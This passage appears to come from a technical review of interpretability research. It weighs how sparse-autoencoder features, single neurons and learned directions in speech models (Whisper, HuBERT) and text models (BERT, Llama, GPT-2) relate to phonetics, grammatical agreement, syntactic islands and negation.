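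At α = 1, false alarms fell by about 70 per cent with little damage to transcription. About a quarter of that reduction came from inserting the autoencoder, before any steering. At α = 3, Whisper stopped raising false alarms because it could no longer recognise speech. Shifting ten features by 3 left the average false-alarm rate at 19 per cent, so the effect depends on a group of features rather than on one or two.

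The test has two weaknesses. The features were selected using a classifier that predicts the same estimate later used to measure success. A count of invented words would be a more independent measure. The test also has no control in which 100 random features are shifted by the same amount.

A follow-up paper, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), compared features with raw activations more closely. Both predicted false alarms about equally well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, features scored 0.74 and raw activations scored 0.76 in Whisper small. In Whisper large-v3, features scored 0.80 and raw activations scored 0.77.

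Steering worked far better with features than with raw activations. In the last layer of Whisper small, shifting 25 features lowered the false alarm rate from 73 to 14 per cent, while steering the raw activations lowered it only to 66 per cent. In large-v3, shifting 10 features lowered it from 87 to 29 per cent. The team tuned the strength of each method separately but didn't match the size of the changes, so some of the advantage may come from making larger changes.

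The side effects show that these features do more than cause false alarms. Steering them raised the character error rate on one collection of Chinese speech from 22 to 79 per cent in Whisper small, and from 9 to 43 per cent in large-v3. The autoencoders had not been trained on Chinese, and inserting them without steering already raised the rates to 30 and 19 per cent on average across layers, so steering caused the rest of the increase.

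### HuBERT's final feed-forward layer

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on about four hours of English sentences. The autoencoder took as input the output of the last feed-forward step in a large HuBERT model that had been fine-tuned for transcription. The 1,024 numbers in each frame of this output are the combined output of 4,096 hidden neurons, not the neurons' individual activity.

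Parra picked the features whose activity varied most and averaged each one's activity within each class of sound. Four of them responded most to affricates, the sounds at the start of "cheese" and "jeans". Others responded more to stops such as [t] than to vowels, and three were active for every class. A small subset of features therefore lines up with phonetic events, but even some of the most active features are polysemantic.

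Parra also reports that the features fire in short bursts, like detectors. The plots mark only frames where a feature exceeds its own 99th percentile, so every feature appears rare. Bursts are also expected because neighbouring frames contain similar sound. The averages by class are better evidence. They show that features prefer some classes, but Parra does not compare the features with HuBERT's raw coordinates or test whether the model uses them.

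The only interventions on single features are demonstrations. Sadov turned down a "th" feature in Whisper's smallest version, and "th" disappeared from several places in the transcript of one recording. In Whisper large-v3, he found a feature that was active at gaps between words where one would expect a comma. Amplifying it a hundredfold filled the transcript of the same recording with commas. This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a feature for syntax, but the feature may only detect a certain kind of pause.

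### Clusters of words

Clustering is another way to look for structure without labels. In *From Words to Waves* (2025), Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues applied it to HuBERT, to the text model BERT and to two models trained on both speech and text. For speech, they averaged the frames of each word to get one vector per word. They grouped the vectors in each layer into 600 clusters. They counted a cluster as matching a linguistic class, such as a part of speech, if at least 90 per cent of its words belonged to that class.

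BERT's clusters matched linguistic classes from the first layers. HuBERT's clusters began to match them in the middle layers and matched most in the upper layers, but overall they matched less than BERT's. Some HuBERT clusters combined sound with meaning or grammar, such as one of names that begin with the "j" sound.

The clusters found by Ersoy and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that speech models devote less capacity to linguistic classes. Each word belongs to only one cluster, so if HuBERT's vectors vary mostly with sound, the clusters will reflect sound even when grammatical information is also present. An autoencoder doesn't have this limitation, because the same word can activate one feature for its first sound and another for its part of speech.

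The team also compared large versions of the two models after training them to classify sentences as positive or negative. Clusters of positive and negative words appeared in the last layers of both, but HuBERT's were mostly positive. HuBERT was also less accurate than BERT on negative sentences (87 per cent compared with 93), while the two were close on positive ones. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that text marks negative opinions more clearly, for example with explicit negation, but they did not test negation separately. Clustering uses every coordinate of a vector at once, so it cannot show whether a class depends on a few units.

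### How much depends on the autoencoder

The strongest reason for caution is that retraining an autoencoder can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, a text model, and found that only 30 per cent of 131,000 features recurred when they changed the random seed. TopK autoencoders, the type *AudioSAE* uses, were less stable than those with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. The results for HuBERT's upper layers are somewhat more encouraging, although the two studies match features differently. Researchers can restrict their claims to features that recur.

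The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. Sadov's smallest dictionary had 200 entries, one of which responded to both "ch" and "sh". In a larger dictionary, a single property can split into several features, and the L1 penalty can encourage this. If each pattern in the four-neuron layer is scaled to length 1, a loud vowel incurs a penalty of 1 for the vowel feature and √2 ≈ 1.41 for loudness, or 2.41 in total. A separate "loud vowel" feature reconstructs the same frame with a penalty of √5 ≈ 2.24. An autoencoder with a spare entry would therefore tend to learn this feature, even though nothing in the layer has changed.

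This may be happening in *AudioSAE*, where many features responded to a particular vowel but not to every instance of it. The count of 1,152 features for "A" thus partly reflects the size of the dictionary. No obvious setting gives the right number of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) varied the strength of the penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, where no single division of the activations stood out.

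A failure to find a feature is equally hard to interpret. *Analysis of whisper tiny using sparse autoencoders* could not separate men's from women's voices with a dictionary three times as wide as the activations, but Aparin and colleagues did so using a small share of their features.

Reconstruction also loses information. In Whisper small, the loss hardly affected performance on English, but in large-v3 the error rate on clear English speech rose from 2.1 per cent to 6.6 per cent, averaged across layers. Experimenters can allow for this by comparing a steered model with one that includes the autoencoder but no steering. The loss does not always affect the property under study. Mariotte, Lebourdais and colleagues (2025) report that sparse features of audio models preserved the information needed to classify singing techniques.

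### Untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises the further objection that features in text models can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. In response, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how strongly each feature entering a feed-forward layer affects each feature leaving it. Fewer of these effects were substantial in trained text models than in the same models with random weights, so the features captured some structure that training created.

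None of the speech studies here includes an untrained network, although speech needs this control at least as much. He and colleagues' probes beat chance on some grammar tasks even with untrained speech models. If a sparse autoencoder also produced an [s] feature from an untrained HuBERT, that would show that the feature reflects acoustics rather than anything the model learned about phones.

### From a feature to a neuron

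A sparse feature is a direction that may involve one neuron or hundreds, like the voicing directions that Choi and colleagues computed from phone labels. Finding a sparse feature shows that a property occurs as a recurring pattern in the activations, and steering the feature can show that the pattern affects the output.

An autoencoder trained on the hidden layer could help to show how many neurons are involved. For a pattern d scaled to length 1, the number of neurons it effectively spans is

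N = 1 / Σ dᵢ⁴.

N is 1 for a pattern on a single neuron, 2 for the [s] pattern in the four-neuron layer, and about 1,000 for a random direction among 3,072 neurons. A low N would point to candidate neurons, but the experimenter would still have to check whether their activity is selective, as the vowel feature on neuron 3 shows.

Aparin et al. and Parra trained their autoencoders on vectors outside the hidden layer, whose individual coordinates have no special status, so N would mean little for them. Their features could still be traced back to neurons. An experimenter could find the hidden neurons whose value vectors point most nearly along the "m" feature's pattern and erase them one by one. If erasing the first neuron removed the feature and raised errors on [m] but not on other phones, the feature would depend on one specialised neuron. If the feature faded only after several hundred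 neurons were erased, it would be a single label for a distributed pattern.

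## Grammar in text language models: one neuron or many

Researchers have tested single units for grammar in text language models but not in speech models. In text models, they can directly compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

### Two early cases

The first well-known unit came from a recurrent network, which reads words in order and passes a list of numbers, its state, from each word to the next. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported in 2017 that one unit of the state was enough to tell positive from negative text (recounted in Hernandez and Andreas, 2021, *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*). This result doesn't show that the network needed the unit, and it concerns sentiment rather than grammar.

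In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM, a recurrent network that can hold information in its state over many words. They found that two "number units" largely handled agreement between distant words, and that other units that tracked sentence structure partly controlled them. According to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), one of these "syntax units" consistently followed the link between the main subject and its verb across different constructions. Its signal could control when a number unit stores a value and when it releases it. In "The boys near the car greet", the number unit would store "plural" at "boys", hold it past "car" and release it at "greet".

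This comes close to a specialised unit, but an LSTM particularly needs one because it can only get the grammatical number of "boys" to the verb by carrying it through every word in between. A transformer can use attention at the verb to retrieve that information, so it may have no neuron that holds number across the intervening words.

### Few neurons for "to", many for plural names

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how many neurons (here, coordinates of the vectors between layers) are needed to predict grammatical labels. They studied ELMo, a recurrent model, and three transformers, including BERT and XLNet. They ranked neurons by a linear classifier's weights, the method Chowdhury and colleagues later used on speech. In BERT, about 400 of 9,984 neurons were enough to predict parts of speech within half a percentage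 point of the full network's accuracy. Predicting a detailed label for each word's syntactic role required about 1,500 neurons.

The labels for interjections and the word "to" relied on few neurons in every model, while the label for plural proper nouns relied on many. Durrani and colleagues conclude that models use fewer neurons to represent words that need no context.

But "to" has its own label in the data, so a neuron that responds to the word can predict the label without any grammar. A classifier has to separate "Americans" from singular names and from ordinary plurals such as "voters" to label it correctly. The counts therefore partly reflect how hard each label is to distinguish from the others.

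Models can encode the same grammar but differ in how specialised their neurons are. BERT and XLNet needed about the same total number of neurons for parts of speech, but XLNet used fewer for each label because its labels shared fewer of them.

### A plural neuron in BERT

The most direct search for grammar neurons used a method from work on facts. Dai and colleagues claimed in 2022 that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is stored in two to five feed-forward neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar, searching the hidden-layer neurons of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2.

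For each prompt, the search scores every neuron by integrated gradients, the method that Sivalingam and Thayasivam applied to WavLM. If w̄ is the neuron's actual value and P(w) is the probability of the right word when the neuron has the value w, the score is

α = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(γw̄) dγ = P(w̄) − P(0).

For a single neuron, the score is how much probability the correct word would lose if the neuron were set to zero. The search keeps neurons that reach 20 per cent of the highest score in at least 70 per cent of the prompts. It then adjusts the second threshold until two to five neurons remain. The small number of neurons therefore results from the search settings and isn't a discovery about BERT, though finding the same neuron for many different prompts can be.

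Niu and colleagues used sentences like "Carl cures those horses", where BERT has to fill in the determiner. They combined 283 determiner-noun pairs with 1,000 sentence frames and ran a neuron search for each pair. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the search selected each of four neurons.

| BERT neuron | "this" | "that" | "these" | "those" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1094, tenth layer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
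| No. 2096, eleventh layer | 88 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| No. 1835, twelfth layer | 92 | 90 | 3 | 0 |
| No. 2686, twelfth layer | 0 | 85 | 0 | 4 |

Niu and colleagues call the first neuron plural and the second singular. Their main text gives 93 and 75 per cent for the second, but the pattern is the same. They rejected the third because its scores were very strong in the few "these" pairs where it appeared. The fourth looks like a neuron for the word "that", since the search never selected it for "this".

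They then set the plural neuron to zero. BERT gave less probability to every plural modifier they tried and more to most singular ones. The probability of modifiers that go with either, such as "the", changed little. The drop for "these" and "those" was expected, because the search picks neurons whose removal lowers the probability of those words. The drop for "several", "both" and "various" is much better evidence, because the search did not use these words. Zeroing the singular neuron had roughly the opposite effect, but a weaker one.

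### How far the plural neuron's influence goes

The intervention shifted BERT's probabilities but rarely changed which determiner was more probable. The next table shows how often BERT gave the right determiner the higher probability before and after the intervention in four sets of sentence pairs.

| Sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain noun | 100% | 94.8% |
| Irregular noun ("oases") | 99.5% | 96.9% |
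| Adjective before the noun | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Adjective before an irregular noun | 97.4% | 95.4% |

By the standard set out at the start, the plural neuron is fairly selective but not necessary, because other parts of BERT carry enough information to get the determiner right nearly every time without it.

The result also depends on which word the model has to choose. GPT-2 and Llama 2 read only from left to right, so they can't use a later noun to choose the determiner. Niu and colleagues therefore had them choose the noun, as in "that grocery store" against "that grocery stores". For singular nouns, the published lists contain 14 neurons in GPT-2, 7 in Llama 2 and more than 30 in BERT, although the same rule seemed to need two neurons when the choice was between four determiners. With many different nouns as answers, the search may be finding neurons for particular words or endings.

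One BERT neuron is on both the list for "himself" and the list for "herself", so it can't be what distinguishes the genders. It may promote such pronouns in general.

Niu and colleagues doubt that any of these neurons store knowledge, partly because the effect on BERT's choices was small. Another reason is that zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered". This word occurs more often with plural nouns, but no agreement rule requires one, since English allows "scattered rioting". They conclude that the neuron responds to which words tend to occur together.

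They also tried ROME, a method that changes a model by rewriting the weights of one feed-forward layer. They edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edit worked for "the authors", but the model still used a plural verb after "the pilots near the taxi drivers". Edits to facts were similarly limited. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still gave Ottawa as the capital in other text it generated.

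This is a strong argument against the idea that a rule or a fact is stored in one place, where an editor can replace it, but a weaker one against specialised neurons. A neuron that raises the probability of plural modifiers, and slightly raises that of words that usually go with plurals, is still specialised mainly for grammatical number. Whether that counts as knowledge depends on the definition. Niu and colleagues use a demanding one, under which a model knows a fact only if it also accepts the fact's paraphrases and consequences.

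### Small subspaces spread over many coordinates

Hernandez and Andreas asked whether BERT might encode grammar in a few directions, even if not in single neurons. They looked for the smallest set of directions from which a probe could predict a property almost as well as from the whole vector. Their probe reduced BERT's 768 coordinates to *d* numbers, one per direction, and then applied a small nonlinear network. They raised *d* until accuracy came within 5 points of the best.

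Identifying parts of speech took only 4 to 10 directions, depending on the layer, and identifying the type of grammatical relation between two words took 5 or 6. Finding which word another word depends on took 13 to 20. When random categories replaced the real parts of speech, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, most layers needed 128 or 256 directions. The vectors therefore store real grammatical categories more compactly than random ones.

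The directions didn't align with single coordinates. Hernandez and Andreas removed input coordinates one at a time from a probe with ten directions, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. For parts of speech, they could remove about a third of the 768 coordinates before accuracy fell noticeably. For grammatical relations, accuracy in some layers began to fall immediately.

Durrani and colleagues, by contrast, found that 4 per cent of BERT's coordinates were enough. The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Durrani and colleagues measured how few coordinates are sufficient by retraining their classifier on the ones they kept, which could come from any layer. Hernandez and Andreas kept the original probe and measured how many coordinates it used, and they call their figure an upper bound. Both studies read the vectors between layers,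 so neither provides much evidence about hidden-layer neurons like the plural neuron.

Hernandez and Andreas also tested whether BERT uses the subspaces. They found three directions that distinguish types of verb and four that distinguish types of noun, and removed each set from the final layer by multiplying the vector by

N = I − UUᵀ,

where I leaves a vector unchanged and the columns of U are the directions to remove. BERT then had to fill a gap in sentences like "The author that the senators hurt is okay". Without the noun directions, it was worse at choosing between "author" and "authors" but chose verbs as well as before. Without the verb directions, the reverse happened. BERT still knew that a noun or a verb belonged in the gap: the total probability of all nouns in the subject's place fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 when the noun directions were gone.

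This is a double dissociation between two sets of directions that each make up less than 1 per cent of the space. But it was found in the last layer, where most of BERT's processing is already complete and the vector mainly determines which word comes out. The experiment therefore shows how BERT represents the word form it will output, but not how it computes the subject's number.

### Swapping a single direction

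The probe in that study learned to predict labels. *Distributed alignment search*, a method by Geiger and colleagues, instead learns a direction by its effect on the model's output. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". The first, the base, gives a vector b at some layer and word. The second, the source, gives a vector s at the same place. The method replaces b with

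b + (saᵀ − baᵀ)a,

where a is a direction of length 1, written as a row. The term saᵀ is the source's value along that direction and baᵀ is the base's. The formula swaps in the source's value and leaves everything at right angles to a as it was. Take b = (3, 1), s = (1, 5) and a = (0.6, 0.8). The values along a are 2.6 for the base and 4.6 for the source, so the new vector is (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6), whose value along a is 4.6. Training adjusts a until the swap makes the model continue the first sentence with "are".

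Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used this method to ask whether languages share their grammar inside a model. They trained single directions in one language and tested them in others, covering 15 languages and four models. Their three constructions were these:

| Construction | Base and source | Next word |
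|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man / men near the cabinet | is / are |
| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because | he / she |
| Filler-gap | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop |

In a filler-gap dependency, a word such as "what" (the filler) stands for something missing later in the sentence (the gap). In "I know what she saw", "what" is the object of "saw", so the verb doesn't need another object after it, as it would in "I know that she saw".

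For all three constructions, a direction trained in one language also worked in the others, and clearly better than in the controls. One control tried to use the direction to switch between unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", and another applied it to a different construction. The controls are needed because training can adjust every coordinate of a, and so might find a direction that changes the output but has little to do with grammar. Directions transferred better between languages with similar syntax. For filler-gap dependencies, belonging to the same language family made no measurable difference.

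So one direction per construction is enough to redirect the model's choice at a given layer and word. The direction is effective at the early words in the lower layers and at the last word in the upper ones. Boguraev and colleagues stress that the method doesn't reveal the whole mechanism. Like the voicing directions in speech models, these directions don't show how many neurons are involved.

### Circuits made of neurons

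Arora and colleagues returned to neurons because they thought earlier comparisons with sparse features had been unfair. Researchers who found neurons harder to use had often treated the output of the feed-forward step, which has no preferred axes, as the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the step's hidden layer instead and searched Llama 3.1 8B for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for a behaviour.

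The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, measured by how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one. A method called RelP scores each neuron by comparing inputs such as "The parents" and "The parent". It freezes the nonlinear parts of the network, such as the attention weights, at the values they take for a given input. This makes the rest of the network linear, so one backward pass gives every neuron's effect on the preference. A neuron's score is the difference in its activity between the two inputs, multiplied by this effect. If a neuron has the value 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the preference for "are", its score is 0.4.

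They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all others to their averages and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the preference for the right verb, and "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the intact model has a preference of 4, the circuit alone 3.6 and nothing 0, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse and averaged only the circuit, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

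With about 200 neurons, the circuits came close to perfect on both measures. Circuits made from the hidden layer were about a hundred times smaller than those made from the feed-forward output. With an older scoring method, sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but with RelP this difference disappeared. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs it imperfectly. The comparison used one published family of autoencoders for Llama, and tests on two Gemma models supported the result.

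These circuits pass a stricter test than BERT's plural neuron did. Zeroing that neuron changed at most about 5 per cent of BERT's choices, while replacing the activations of 200 neurons in Llama with averages removes nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Llama has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, so 200 is less than one in 2,000. Agreement in this model therefore depends mostly on a small group of neurons, rather than on a single neuron or on the whole network evenly.

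Two features of the test probably make the circuits look smaller than they are. The ablation covers only feed-forward neurons, so attention heads can still carry the subject's number to the verb. Arora and colleagues also built a separate circuit for each of four sentence templates and tested it on 40 new pairs from the same template, so a circuit for agreement in ordinary text might need many more neurons.

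They did find one neuron with a large effect of its own, though not on grammar. When the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a neuron in layer 23 pushes it to name a capital. Changing the strength of this neuron alone made the model answer with the state ("Texas") instead of the capital ("Austin") for most of 50 such questions.

### Is there an island detector?

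According to some accounts, single units detect *syntactic islands*, constructions from which a question word cannot move. English speakers can turn "She smiled at it" into "I know what she smiled at", but most find "I know what she hates art and loves" odd. The linguist John Ross described these restrictions in 1967. They interest researchers because children seem to learn them without being told which sentences are impossible.

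Language models respond to many islands, but it is unclear whether they follow a grammatical rule. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, reports an argument by Chowdhury and Zamparelli that factors outside grammar can explain these responses. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes largely positive results for large models, but notes that they miss known exceptions to islands. Models trained on 10 to 100 million words, an amount closer to what a child hears, failed to learn some islands at all.

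No published study seems to show a single neuron or attention head that detects islands. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) has the nearest result, which concerns single directions. It studies pairs of verb phrases joined by "and", where the strength of the island depends on the words. People usually accept "I know what he looked down and saw", although it has the same form as the sentence about hating art.

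To measure whether a model accepts such a sentence, they used surprisal S, which is high when the model gives a word a low probability:

[S(it | what) − S(it | that)] − [S(full stop | what) − S(full stop | that)].

The first bracket is large if "what" lowers the probability the model gives to an object after the verb. The second is strongly negative if "what" raises the probability that the sentence ends there. A model that accepts the gap therefore gets a high score. Across 25 models, the correlation between these scores and human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

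Boguraev and Mahowald then used distributed alignment search in three small models. They first trained directions on simple sentences such as "I saw what she got". These directions also worked on the joined verb phrases, and worked better the more readily the model accepted the gap. So the models seem to use their ordinary filler-gap mechanism here, and islands partly block it. Next they trained directions to turn unacceptable cases into acceptable ones, using sentences such as "I saw what she baked cookies and won" and "I saw what she looked down and saw". For verb phrases not used in the training, position along these directions also tracked how far the model accepted the phrase.

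A direction like this might track whether the first verb already has an object, rather than detect islands as such. In many of the acceptable sentences the first verb has no object ("looked down"), while in the unacceptable ones it does ("baked cookies"). Separating the two explanations would require acceptable sentences in which the first verb has an object, such as "what she took the bus and bought". The study also covers only one kind of island, and a real island detector should respond to other kinds too.

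Some of the directions lie in the hidden layer, where single neurons are meaningful. Each of these directions is a list of weights, one per neuron, so the measure N from the previous section would show how many neurons it effectively spans. If a few neurons dominated, an experimenter could switch them off and see whether the model began to accept "I know what she hates art and loves".

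## Negation in text language models

Negation seems a natural place to look for a specialised unit, because a single word such as "not" can reverse what a model should say next. The term "negation neuron" could mean a cue unit, which responds to the word "not" itself; a scope unit, which responds to the words that "not" applies to; or an answer unit, which changes the model's next word. Claims about attention heads are ambiguous in the same way.

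### Cue, scope and answer

Take the unfinished sentence "A bird that does not fly but swims is a", which a model should continue with "penguin" rather than "eagle". Three invented units might take these values as the model reads it:

| Unit | At "not" | At "fly" | At "swims" | At the final "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scope | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cue unit detects only the word "not". It would respond the same way to "A bird that does not swim but flies is a", where "eagle" is a good answer, so its activity doesn't show which verb the negation applies to. It would also fire in "A duck not only flies but swims", where "not" negates neither verb. Removing the unit might leave the continuation unchanged, because other units could pass information about "not" to later layers.

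Answer units are also difficult to identify because a unit that raises the probability of "penguin" here might do the same after "A black and white bird that swims is a". It would then be a general penguin unit, active with or without negation.

Programs that annotate negation in text treat detecting cues and marking their scope as separate tasks. *NegBERT* (2019), which adapts BERT for both, assigns each token one of five labels to detect cues and one of two labels to mark their scope.

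### Heads and features for cue and scope

In 2020, Zhao and Bethard tested whether attention heads in BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, link the words inside the scope of a negation to its cue. Several heads consistently attended from those words to the cue before any training on negation, and did better than a fixed-offset baseline, according to a review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021). *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) reports that training the models to mark scope then made the average head more sensitive to negation. However, a clear attention pattern may matter little to the output, as Timkey and Linzen's tests of subject heads show.

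*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) measured how individual attention heads affect GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B when the models have to name the negation cue in a sentence or the words in its scope. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average over prompts for the task and recorded how much more probable the right answer became. The most effective heads were in the middle and late layers. But a head can help with such a task by carrying the instruction ("copy out the negated words"), so these need not be the heads that process "not" in ordinary text.

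Sparse autoencoder features are the clearest match to the cue and scope units. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) selected one feature in each of three models for its effect on English sentences, then used that feature to steer the model in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese.

| Model | Where the selected feature is active |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 4 | on negation words, in all four languages |
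| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | on words in negated contexts |
| Qwen3.5 9B, layer 10 | on both |

All three features strongly controlled whether the output was affirmative or negative. One feature selected using English also worked in three other languages, which is good evidence that it represents more than the English word "not". This result also shows that amplifying a cue feature can change the output. But steering doesn't show that the model needs the feature, and the feature may span many neurons.

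### The Negation Effect Score

Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for negation heads in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, with seven forms of negation: "not", "never", "no", "does not", "doesn't", "can't" and "cannot". For each pair they calculated a Negation Effect Score,

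NES = log P(t | a) − log P(t | n),

where t is a target word, a is the affirmative beginning of the sentence and n is the negated one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Paris" has a probability of 0.40 after "The capital of France is" and 0.05 after "The capital of France is not". The score is then ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

Mofael and colleagues count any score above zero as a failure, because it means the model prefers the target in the affirmative sentence. GPT-2 does very badly by that standard.

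| Template | Average score | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 3.76 | 100% |
| Capital of | 2.04 | 100% |
| Can (ability) | 0.96 | 60% |
| Has an object | 0.08 | 51% |
| Drives a vehicle | −2.26 | 25% |

The standard is questionable. If the target is the true completion, as "Paris" is above, a model that handles "not" correctly should make it less probable, giving a positive score. An average of 2.04 for capitals would then mean that negation correctly cut the target's probability to about an eighth.

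To locate the heads, the team used pairs of sentences about ability, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They ran the negated sentence but replaced one head's output at the last word before the target with its output from the affirmative sentence. The heads whose replacement raised the score most were concentrated in layers 4 to 6, with head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4 among those with the largest effects. The team selected heads on 938 pairs and tested them on another 402.

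Setting the selected heads to zero raised the score for all five forms of negation in the test, including "doesn't" and "can't". Removing random heads made no clear difference. Replacing the selected heads' activations with affirmative ones raised the score further. Mofael and colleagues interpret both increases as a shift towards the affirmative reading, and conclude that a small circuit handles negation.

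The selected heads do affect the prediction, but the direction of the effect doesn't fit the claim that they carry the difference between "can" and "cannot". The intervention changes only the negated run, so log P(t | a) in the paper's formula stays fixed, and the score can rise only if the target becomes *less* probable after the negated beginning. Suppose the log-probability is −1 in the affirmative run and −2 in the negated run, giving a score of 1. If affirmative activations made the negated run behave like the affirmative one, its log-probability would rise to −1 and the score would fall to 0. A rise to 1.5 means that the log-probability fell to −2.5, further from the affirmative run.

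The outside test, on the 360 public sentence pairs of xNot360, adds little evidence. Removing the eight top heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting affirmative activations raised it to 0.764. The drop of 0.007 corresponds to less than 1 per cent of the target's probability and is in the opposite direction to the change in the ability sentences. Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads may favour factual, affirmative statements in their templates but pick up local negation words in natural text. If so, the heads would not be reliable as either cue units or answer units.

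### Construction and suppression

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two ways. By suppression, it would promote animals in general and then push down amphibians. By construction, it would first build a representation of "not an amphibian", which would then promote mammals or birds. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested both ideas on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 162 questions in four wordings each. They traced the processing in three steps:

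1. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the end of the negated phrase, here "amphibian".
2. Attention in the middle layers, especially around layer 14 of Llama's 32, carries a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt.
3. Feed-forward layers, roughly 17 to 25, promote words that fit it.

For the first step, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish negated from affirmative prompts using the vector at the end of the phrase. It was almost perfect by layer 4. But the affirmative prompts have "indeed" where the negated ones have "not", so the classifier may partly detect "indeed". The test also covers only the negated phrase. Showing that the model marks scope would require finding less trace of "not" at words outside the phrase, such as "swims" in the penguin sentence.

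Causal evidence supports the second step. Zhou and colleagues prevented the prompt's last token from attending to anything but itself and the first token, a few layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they did this around layer 14. Replacing the attention output there with the output from the affirmative prompt had a similar effect.

Zhou and colleagues examined this attention output with the *logit lens*, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix and lists the words the vector would favour. The list included "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for a place not near the ocean. A second language model checked whether any of the top ten words in each of nine layers was related to "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase, and found such a word for more than 80 per cent of examples. Among the words whose scores the output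 lowered most, it found some related to Y for only about 30 per cent of examples. They conclude that models use both mechanisms and that construction is more important.

That comparison favours construction because the judge had 90 words per example to find a match in, and far more words are compatible with "not in Asia" than are related to "Asia". Running the same judge on the top words from unrelated prompts would show how many matches arise by chance.

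The third step comes closest to studying single units. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine about 50 features for each of 20 examples, and found 13 features they could interpret, in 8 of the examples. After "operating systems that are not open source", one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". Another promoted "metal" and "silver" after a prompt about things that aren't gases. These look like features for Windows and for metals, and a prompt without "not", such as "proprietary operating systems", might activate them just as well. They help produce the answer to a negated prompt, but nothing suggests that they represent negation.

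### Correct processing with wrong answers

The models often got negated prompts wrong, although their internal steps look sensible. Six base models preferred the right word in 92 to 97 per cent of affirmative prompts but in only 45 to 58 per cent of negated ones. For example, "An animal that cannot fly is a" could produce "bird". In at least 95 per cent of pairs, negation did shift the models' preference towards the right one of two candidate answers, but often not far enough.

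Zhou and colleagues attribute errors on negated prompts to "shortcut" heads in the later layers, which promote words associated with the phrase whether or not it is negated. When they blocked attention from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent in Llama and from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent in Mistral. They chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller. A working negation unit could have little visible effect on accuracy if later heads override it, so a search that relies on accuracy could miss it.

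### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested models' final answers on a much larger scale in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing collections about facts, fictional worlds and images. After removing unclear cases, they had 105,048 pairs, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city other than Madrid is an acceptable answer to the second question.

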